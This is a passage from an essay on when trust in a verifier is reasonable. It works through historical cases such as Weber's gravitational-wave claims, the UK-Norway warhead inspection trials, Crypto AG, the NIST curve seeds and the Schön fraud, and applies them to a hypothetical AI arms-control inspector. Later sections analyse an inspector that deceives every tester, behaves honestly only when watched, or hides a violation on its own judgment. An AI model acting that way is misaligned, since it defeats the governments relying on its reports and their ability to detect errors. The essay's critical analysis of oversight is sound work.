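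Regnault's test can rule out a type of thermometer if thermometers of that type disagree, but it cannot show that the type is accurate, because they may all make the same error. Agreement between AI inspectors has the same limit. Relying on it also carries a risk that measuring boiling water does not, because a rival can deliberately exploit a blind spot the inspectors share.

### The experimenter's regress

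Regnault could at least assume that there was heat to measure. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute among physicists over whether their instruments were detecting anything. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, were disturbing large aluminium bars in his laboratories, but other teams built detectors and found nothing.

Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that such disputes involve an *experimenter's regress*. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether the waves are there. Weber could therefore say that his critics had built poor detectors, and they could say that his detectors were picking up noise. Collins concluded that experiments alone could not end the argument, and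 that it ended when physicists came to agree on whose experiments counted.

Physicists tried to break the circle by calibrating the bars with small electrical pulses of known strength. The critics' method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Collins replied that the test was decisive only for people who assumed that gravitational waves resemble the pulses.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the philosophy of experiment, answered in 1994 that the critics had good reasons for their verdict. They had also tried Weber's preferred method on their own data and still found nothing. An error in one of Weber's computer programs had produced false signals. He had reported simultaneous signals in his own data and another group's, but a time-zone mix-up meant the recordings he compared were more than four hours apart.

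Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger than Collins's. Anyone can see that a method is faulty if it finds simultaneous signals in recordings made at different times, whatever they believe about gravitational waves. Most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by about 1975, six years after he made it. But Collins was right that calibration depends on the test signal being like the real one. The governments' mock launchers have the same weakness, because the rival's launchers may look different from the mock ones.

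Physicists finally detected gravitational waves in 2015 with LIGO, a far more sensitive instrument. Five years earlier, a few members of the LIGO team had secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues analysed it for months and prepared a paper before learning it was a test. Secret tests like those with mock launchers are therefore practical even in a very large project.

### Inspecting a warhead with the host's equipment

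A state that is dismantling nuclear warheads, unlike a source of gravitational waves, has reasons to interfere with the instruments used to check it. An inspector needs a detector to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. If the host supplies the detector, the host may have altered it to give a false pass. If the inspector brings it, it may secretly record the warhead's design. The UK government therefore wanted both sides to confirm that any equipment matched an agreed specification, could not acquire sensitive information and could perform only agreed tasks.

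From 2007, British and Norwegian experts tried to build such a device together. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe their "information barrier", a radiation detector connected to a box with two lights. Green means the declared material is present, and red means it is absent or there is too little of it. The box then deletes the measurements. Like the AI inspector, it takes in secret data and outputs only a verdict, but its software does a much simpler job.

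The experts tried it in June 2009 in an exercise in Norway. The countries reversed roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state called Torland that was dismantling a bomb and Britain playing the inspectors. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors used the box four times and got a green light each time. They also put glitter in glue on the seals so that swapping a seal would change the pattern, but some of the seals peeled off the painted walls.

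By the end, the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout, but nothing they had done could confirm that it was a bomb of the declared type. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem", and they left it unsolved. The inspectors therefore had to rely on the declaration of the host, Torland. If Torland had presented a convincing fake at the start, the inspectors would have tracked the fake, and no later step in the exercise would have exposed it.

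The inspectors also did not check the equipment that the host supplied, and both sides pretended that someone had. The design does make a check easier, because it uses standard parts that the host can replace at the inspectors' request, and the inspectors can then examine the parts in detail. A host could also supply ten copies of a part, and the inspectors would choose one at random to use and take the other nine away. A host that had altered one copy would have a 10% chance of getting it into use and a 90% chance of handing it to the inspectors. This method works only if the inspectors can recognise an alteration. They must also choose and remove the copies before the measurement, because the part that processes the data may hold secrets afterwards.

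Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the box could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The team had written its software in two ways, one without a compiler like the one Thompson corrupted, to find out which was easier to authenticate. After eight years the box was still only a research tool, which is discouraging for mechanical checking because the partners were allies and the box had to recognise only one kind of material.

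The same paper distinguishes trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating. It warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust for confidence. During the 2009 exercise, the two teams became friendlier as the week went on.

### Crypto AG

Governments that bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG had less protection than the inspectors, because they relied on the maker's reputation. Daily Sabah (2020) reports that the company supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, between the end of the Second World War and the start of this century. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company and had the machines rigged so that the two agencies could easily break the codes.

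According to Gizmodo, the company made its first deal with the CIA in 1951, and most of its employees apparently never knew who controlled it. *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (DW, 2020) recounts that the two agencies signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 and ran the company jointly. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reported that the CIA read the messages of allies and adversaries for decades.

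Customers could not have detected the problem by using the machines, which encrypted and decrypted messages reliably and kept most eavesdroppers from reading them. Only an expert who studied the cipher, or someone who learned who owned the company, could have found it. In the 1970s a Crypto AG engineer, Peter Frutiger, strengthened Syria's machines on his own initiative. After American eavesdroppers complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages, the company dismissed him.

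Other signs reached the public. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, and in 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines. When the full story appeared in 2020, Schneier (2020) called it "not new news" in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*. Yet many governments had kept buying the machines. Public suspicion became serious about 25 years after the Munich agreement, and proof came 50 years after it. The proof came from internal CIA and BND histories, without which the matter might still be in doubt.

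The Crypto AG case weakens the commercial argument for trusting a chip maker that sells to both rivals. Fear of losing customers may keep an ordinary company honest, but Crypto AG's owners wanted intelligence more than profit, so a government that relies on this argument also needs to know who owns the chip maker. The Soviet Union and China suspected Crypto AG's Western ties and never bought its machines. They were right to treat those ties as a reason not to trust the machines, even without proof of a flaw.

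### The unexplained seeds

Suspicion of an intelligence agency can also be mistaken. In 2000 the American standards institute NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that much of the internet's security relies on. Their makers took an arbitrary number, called a seed, scrambled it with a function that is very hard to reverse, and used the output to set part of the equation (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*).

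The official phrase for this, which Valsorda had quoted in 2023, was "verifiably at random". The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, which did not explain where it got them, so outsiders could verify only that a curve came from its seed. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness in one curve out of every 10¹⁸, it might have tried seeds until it found one that produced a weak curve. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that people had reason to be suspicious, because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

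Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best earlier explanation of where the curves' seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, was said to have made them from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023, and nobody could recall the exact words. That year Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a prize to anyone who could work out the seeds' origin.

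In October 2026 a Claude model traced the curve seeds to an ordinary random number generator that the NSA's programmers had started from the computer's clock. The seed for the most widely used curve came from a run begun at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The story about the phrase was wrong. It seems to have been an honest mistake, but it had sent people looking for the wrong thing.

Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure to verify the result. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a match by coincidence is practically impossible. As with a Lean proof, the answer was hard to find but is easy to check. Anyone who can program can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to trust Claude, Anthropic or the NSA on this point.

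It is unclear why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that seem to have qualified. To allow for this, Valsorda supposes that the agency could have chosen any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, which gives about a billion options. The best-known proposal for how the NSA might have rigged the curves needed about 10²¹ options. The agency could still have aimed for a weakness that affects one curve in a billion, but outside researchers would probably have noticed such a common weakness in 25 years of study.

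It took 26 years to clear up a doubt that a few lines of documentation could have prevented. Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, but Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, says that such doubts erode trust. A common remedy is to derive seeds from something familiar, such as the digits of pi. But Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and colleagues showed that a dishonest designer can try many innocent-looking constants and recipes until one gives the desired curve. The two governments have a better way to choose the random numbers they use to train the inspector. Each could commit in advance to a secret random number, and they could then combine the two. As long as one of them chose at random, neither could steer the result.

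### The Schön fraud

Scientists, like Crypto AG's customers, often rely on reputation. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, invented or altered much of the data behind a series of astonishing results, including transistors made from single layers of molecules. In 2001 he was an author of a new paper every eight days on average, and some colleagues expected him to win a Nobel Prize.

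Journals and readers trusted Schön's figures, and so did his co-authors, many of whom had supplied materials or ideas. Other laboratories tried and failed to repeat his experiments, but for a long time this did not expose him. They could not tell whether his results were false or they lacked his skill, which is another case of the experimenter's regress. He also said that some of his best devices depended on a particular machine at his old university in Konstanz.

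In the spring of 2002, the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs in different papers, supposedly showing different devices, contained identical random noise. Real noise does not repeat, so they could recognise the problem without rebuilding the devices. As in Franklin's point about the mismatched recordings, this check did not depend on knowing the right result.

Bell Labs appointed a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, and it reported that September. It examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data files, and his devices were damaged or gone. He had made nearly all the measurements alone, and no colleague had witnessed the most important results. The earliest misconduct the committee found had occurred about four years before its report.

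The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct and found that most had met their responsibilities. But it questioned whether Bertram Batlogg, the distinguished physicist who led much of the work, should have demanded stronger evidence for such extraordinary claims. It left the question open because scientists had no agreed view of co-authors' responsibilities to one another.

Hardwig was right that no author of a large paper can check everything, but Schön's co-authors missed a much smaller check. One of them could have asked to watch Schön measure one of his remarkable devices, which would have taken an afternoon and would not have required repeating his work or mastering his methods. Schön would have had great difficulty producing the result. The request would have tested Hardwig's condition that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

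## What separates reasonable trust from blind trust

If one of Schön's co-authors had watched him take a measurement and then vouched for it, a sceptical reader could still have asked why anyone should believe the co-author. The two governments face the same question about whatever they choose as the end point of the chain. Their trust in it looks blind unless they check that it deserves trust, but checking adds a link to the chain, which then ends with whoever did the checking.

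O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, doubts that more checking could ever remove this dilemma. Auditors scrutinise accounts, examiners mark students and the police investigate crimes, but she asks whether each of them is trustworthy in turn. She thinks the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that people need trust precisely because every guarantee is incomplete. But she also thinks people can place trust well or badly, so trust need not be blind just because it lacks a complete guarantee.

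### Reasons that are not complete checks

The main way out of the dilemma is to argue that trust can rest on evidence that falls short of a complete check. A government that knows a chip maker sells to both it and its rival has some reason to think the maker is honest, even if nobody has inspected the factory.

Someone could have forged the sales figures, so this reason needs support too, but a doubtful reason can still be worth having. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that the maker is honest, and that honest makers are three times as likely as dishonest ones to sell to both sides. Genuine figures showing sales to both sides would raise that chance to 87.5%. If the government is only 90% sure that the figures are genuine, and would treat forged figures as proof of dishonesty, the chance still rises to about 79%.

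This does not stop the regress. The sales figures depend on customs records, the records depend on customs officers, and at some point the government accepts a reason it has not examined. But the regress becomes tolerable because the government can estimate how much it would lose if that reason were false. The reason no longer has to be beyond doubt, only likely enough to be sound given what is at stake.

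Dormandy explains why that margin varies. Whether trust is rational depends partly on what people value and what else they could do. A father who wants to teach his teenage daughter to be trustworthy may rationally leave her in charge of the house for a weekend, even if he thinks she will probably wreck it. Someone dangling from a cliff may rationally trust a bitter enemy to pull them up, because the alternative is certain death. Dormandy uses both cases against the common view that it is rational to trust people to do something only if the evidence on balance supports believing that they will do it. She rightly does not extend her point to belief, since wanting to be rescued is no evidence that the enemy will help.

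The person on the cliff may be trusting blindly and still be sensible. The governments are less desperate, because they can refuse to sign. Let G be what a government gains by relying on a sound inspector, L what it loses by relying on an unsound one, and p the probability that the inspector is sound. Signing is worthwhile only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must be greater than

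L / (G + L).

If trusting an unsound inspector would do 19 times as much harm as trusting a sound one would do good, the government must be more than 95% sure that the inspector is sound before trusting it. Two governments with the same evidence may therefore reasonably disagree about whether to trust the same inspector if one has more to lose.

### An interest in being reliable

The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that one of the most common reasons to trust people is that they have an interest in being trustworthy. He called this "encapsulated interest". On this account, I trust you because you value our relationship and want it to continue, which gives you an interest in taking my interests seriously. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes this definition from Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). A mechanic who wants a customer to return, for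 example, has an interest in repairing the brakes properly, and the customer can know this without knowing anything about the mechanic's character.

Many philosophers object that this is not trust. Dormandy argues that people who count on each other's self-interest are merely relying on each other and have no grounds to feel betrayed if that fails. Lawrence Becker went further, arguing that trust of Hardin's kind amounts to knowledge and power. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks Becker oversimplifies. Even if Becker is right, knowledge of a developer's interests and power over its future income are both good for a government to have.

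More seriously, a valuable relationship deters betrayal only if the betrayal is likely enough to be discovered. Dormandy compares a speaker's reputation to a driving licence that a museum visitor leaves as a deposit for an audio guide. The deposit works because the museum notices when a visitor doesn't return the guide. Suppose that a developer would gain g by secretly favouring one side, that its future business with the two governments is worth V, and that the chance of discovery is d. Self-interest favours honesty only if dV is greater than g. With a 5% chance of discovery, the future business must be worth more than 20 times the gain, and with no chance of discovery, no amount of future business would deter betrayal.

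People's real interests can also differ from their apparent ones, as Crypto AG's customers found. A strong interest in being reliable does not make anyone competent. A developer may still have built a faulty inspector even if the inspector's failure would bankrupt the company.

### Evidence that outsiders can assess

O'Neill thinks that public debate asks too much about whom people trust and too little about who deserves it. O'Neill's talk *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures describe attitudes, which may have little to do with the evidence about who deserves trust. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents who distrusted the measles vaccine exposed their children to a greater danger than the one they feared.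 Misplaced distrust can also harm governments, since one that rejects an honest inspector may lose an agreement that would have made it safer.

O'Neill argues that people need evidence that a particular party is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, in a form that non-experts can use. Her earlier lectures describe people getting this evidence by asking questions, tracing claims to their sources and watching how well the claims hold up. Publishing more information does not give them this evidence, and neither does agreement among many sources, since reading extra copies of a newspaper does not make its stories more credible.

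She also warns that efforts to hold people to account can damage what they are meant to protect. When officials judge schools by exam passes, the schools have a reason to choose easier exams. Similarly, if an inspector must reach a certain test score, its developer has a reason to train it for the test.

O'Neill's condition is hard to meet because evidence is often accurate or usable but not both. She gives the example of school league tables, which are easy to read only because they treat a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other. Her other example is medical consent forms, which may be complete and accurate but which many patients sign without understanding. A technical report on the inspector's weights would resemble the consent form, and a single safety score would resemble the league table. O'Neill would like people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and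 report on it independently, but outsiders then have to trust those people.

She also points out that untrustworthy people must hide their untrustworthiness to succeed. Good evidence is therefore hardest to get about the parties that most need watching. Her condition is still the one a government can do most to meet, because it can design tests whose results its ministers can understand. For example, a minister can question the claim "The inspector found 190 of the 200 launchers we hid."

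### Trust that survives being understood

Baier proposed a test of whether a trusting relationship is morally decent. Each party relies on something in the other, such as affection, fear or ignorance. The relationship is bad to the extent that this would weaken if the other knew it was being relied on.

Her example is a husband who leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. If he counts on her love for them, she can know this without loving them any less. If he counts on her fear of losing his financial support, she is likely to resent it once she finds out, and to look for ways to escape his power. The test applies to her as well. If she relies on him not to notice that she is raising the children against his wishes, the arrangement lasts only until he finds out.

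The governments can use Baier's test to identify reasons for trust that could disappear, though she does not offer it as a test of whether trust is sensible. She accepts that the husband may be sensible to go on trusting his wife while his threats still work. If a government trusts the inspector because the inspector does not realise that some launchers are fake, that reason could disappear. A biased inspector that learned about the fakes would have a motive to work out which they were. A government that relies on its rival's fear of exposure is in a better position, because the rival already knows about this reliance and is no less afraid. Baier allows for such cases, as when people openly rely on fear of the police to prevent some crimes.

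She was dissatisfied that the test considers two parties at a time, because people's willingness to honor one person's trust depends on their relationships with everyone else. A developer may be proud to learn that a foreign government relies on its professional standards and still give in to a demand from its own government.

Baier's account also explains why good will is not enough. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention, because the parents did not hand over that decision. An AI inspector that concealed a small violation to prevent a war would make the same mistake on a larger scale, because it would be making a foreign policy decision for governments that were relying on it to report.

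### Exposure to correction

Another proposal is that trust is reasonable if other people can find and correct the trusted party's mistakes. Lumbroso (2026) develops this in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* for people who delegate work to AI agents. He worries that human oversight often means only approving or rejecting the result, which a person can do without understanding it. He wants each important choice to come with a testable statement of what would have changed it, so that a third party can check it.

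For example, the inspector might report that a building is not a large data centre because it uses too little electricity, and add that it would have reported otherwise if consumption had exceeded 50 megawatts. An engineer could then give the inspector altered records showing 60 megawatts and see whether its report changed. If the report stayed the same, the stated reason was not the real one, or was only part of it.

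Lumbroso has some evidence that explanations without this feature do little good. He cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Later research on language models found a similar effect, but people judged better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

He also argues that a recorded reason requires less trust than an approval passed through several people. The last person to receive the approval has to trust everyone who passed it on, whereas anyone along the chain can examine a recorded reason for themselves, provided nobody has tampered with the record. This does not remove the end point of the regress, but it reduces how much depends on the people in between.

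The proposal's weakness is that correction requires someone who can recognise a mistake. Lumbroso describes having AI agents build a mobile app in a programming language he did not know. He could check whether the app did what he wanted, but he could only read and question the agents' reasons for how they wrote the code. The governments would often be in that position. An inspector could also state an accurate threshold for electricity but leave out a second power line it had noticed. Lumbroso's three examples of successful delegation all come from his own work, and he calls them illustrations, so it is still unknown how well the method would work between adversaries.

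### Whether blindness matters

All these conditions assume that people should have a reason for their trust. Nguyen's account might seem to conflict with that assumption, because he thinks one form of trust means no longer asking whether something will do its job. People who trust an online calendar, for example, simply go to the events it lists. Dormandy describes a stronger view, held by some philosophers of testimony, that weighing further evidence about a speaker destroys trust in that speaker.

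But people can stop asking questions for good or bad reasons. A climber who has inspected a rope, and who would throw it away after a hard fall, has good reason not to think about it on the rock face. A climber who found the rope in a ditch may be just as untroubled without any such reason. People with the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes may not notice when they need to start asking again. Governments can guard against this better than individuals, by agreeing in advance on dates and events that will reopen the question, such as any retraining of the inspector.

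Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, makes the more radical argument that blind trust is not a problem in itself. He is an instrumentalist, meaning that he judges ways of forming beliefs by whether they lead to truth and avoid error. He imagines Ted, who believes everything he reads in certain online sources and knows nothing about their credentials. If the sources are unreliable, Ted will form false beliefs. Someone could solve this by teaching Ted to judge his sources or by giving him better ones. Schools often do the second, choosing competent teachers and accurate textbooks so that pupils can believe them without checking.

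Ahlstrom-Vij requires that Ted's sources be reliable by more than luck. They must also be reliable in situations that could easily have arisen, just as a good school makes sure its substitute teachers are competent. If they meet that condition, he sees no point in blaming Ted for failing to check them, since Ted would keep relying on them if he checked well and might abandon them for worse ones if he checked badly.

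This is a good defence of Ted, and of the millions of citizens who would never examine an AI inspector themselves. But pupils can safely trust their teachers without checking only because somebody else chose the teachers carefully. The two governments have to choose the inspector themselves, so it doesn't help them to know that blind trust is harmless when the source is reliable. They are still trying to find out whether it is. A rival could also easily have tampered with the inspector, so even an accurate one might not be reliable in Ahlstrom-Vij's sense.

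### Competent, falsifiable and virtuous

In 2026 Marchal and colleagues at Google combined several of these ideas when they proposed that AI agents that gather and spread knowledge should be competent, falsifiable and virtuous. A competent agent performs well in its field and can tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. A falsifiable agent presents its claims in a way that would allow others to prove them wrong. A virtuous agent avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and changes its view when the evidence changes.

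On this view, an agent does not need a good character. If it reliably behaves as a virtuous person would, that serves the same purpose, whatever happens inside it. This sensibly avoids a long argument about machine minds, but much then depends on what counts as "reliably", because an agent that is honest only when someone might catch it lying will look virtuous in every test.

Marchal and colleagues describe the honesty of current leading models as limited and brittle, and the detection of strategic deceit as largely an open problem. They add that agents working among other agents might learn that deception is useful, and suggest penalising an agent that reaches its goal by misleading someone. The penalty would help only when the grader noticed the deception. Otherwise, training might teach agents to deceive in ways that graders miss.

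They also consider what to do when two trustworthy agents contradict each other. A third "verifier" agent could study both agents' records and decide between them, then log its reasoning so that people could audit it. The dilemma of the end point then applies to the verifier. Still, a logged decision is better than an unexplained one, for the reason Lumbroso gives.

### Two possible end points

Suppose the two governments have to choose between a developer's assurance and joint testing. In the first case, the company that trained the inspector tells them that it has tested the system and found it competent and honest. In the second, each state sends its own team to examine the system. Each team also hides mock launchers on its own state's territory, and the inspector passes only if both teams agree. The table compares these end points, and the last column covers the case where the inspector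 can deceive anyone who tests it.

| Condition | Developer's assurance | Joint testing | If the AI can deceive every tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in being reliable | Partly met: the company wants both governments' business but answers to one state | Mostly met: each team wants to expose a bias towards the other side | People's interests are the same, but they no longer bear on whether the AI is honest |
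| Evidence outsiders can assess | Mostly unmet: outsiders have little beyond the company's word | Met for the two governments, less so for other countries | Fails silently: the results look excellent |
| Trust that survives being understood | Met if the governments rely on the company's fear of scandal, which it knows about | Met between the teams, doubtful for the hidden tests | Fails silently: the AI knows which cases are tests |
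| Exposure to correction | Mostly unmet: outsiders cannot repeat the company's tests | Met: either team can repeat a test or object | Fails silently: no error comes to light |

The developer's assurance has some value. The company probably knows more about the system than anyone else, and by Goldman's standards the governments could learn something from the company's record and sources of income. But nearly everything they learned would be about the company rather than the system, and the rival of the company's home state would have good reason to discount it.

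Joint testing does better on every condition except Baier's, mainly because neither government has to take the company's word. It may do worse on Baier's, since the hidden tests rely on the inspector's ignorance. The two teams' shared verdict is valuable because their interests are opposed, but if both governments badly want the agreement, both teams may feel pressure to pass the inspector. The teams must also do separate work. If the second team only countersigns the first team's results, its signature adds no evidence, like O'Neill's extra copy of the newspaper.

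An inspector that could deceive every tester would defeat both end points. The developer's assurance would be sincere but false. The two teams would watch the inspector find almost all their launchers and agree that it was sound, and ministers would fully understand the results. Over the following years nobody would find a mistake to correct, and the inspector's clean record would look like a further reason to trust it.

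Baier's condition is the most useful one in the table for seeing this danger in advance. Before testing begins, the teams can ask whether the results would mean the same thing if the inspector knew which launchers were fake. If not, their trust depends on the inspector's ignorance, and they can look for evidence that doesn't, such as how the inspector's behaviour changes when researchers alter its beliefs about its examiners.

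How much the danger matters depends on how likely it is. Suppose a government initially thinks there is an 85% chance that the inspector is sound, a 12% chance that it is unsound in a way that tests would reveal, and a 3% chance that it can deceive every tester. After perfect test results, the chance that it is sound is 85/88, or about 97%. That is enough for a government that needs to be 95% sure, but not for one that needs to be 99% sure because it would lose 99 times as much from an unsound inspector as it would gain from a sound one. More tests of the same kind would not raise the chance above 97%. If the initial 15% chance of unsoundness came entirely from inspectors that could deceive every tester, even perfect results would leave the chance of soundness at 85%.

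The governments could not get the 3% figure from the tests. They would have to estimate it from other evidence, such as how the developer trained the system and whether researchers had caught similar systems deceiving people. When they stopped checking that estimate, they would be placing terminal trust in it. That trust would not be blind, because it would rest on evidence, but the estimate might well be wrong.

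They have more control over how much harm a mistake would do. A government that dismantled ten of its 400 launchers, waited, and compared the inspector's reports with its own intelligence would risk much less than one that dismantled them all in the first year. If the possible loss at that stage were only four times the possible gain, the government would need to be just over 80% sure of the inspector, and it could reasonably begin with one it would be reckless to trust with all 400 launchers.
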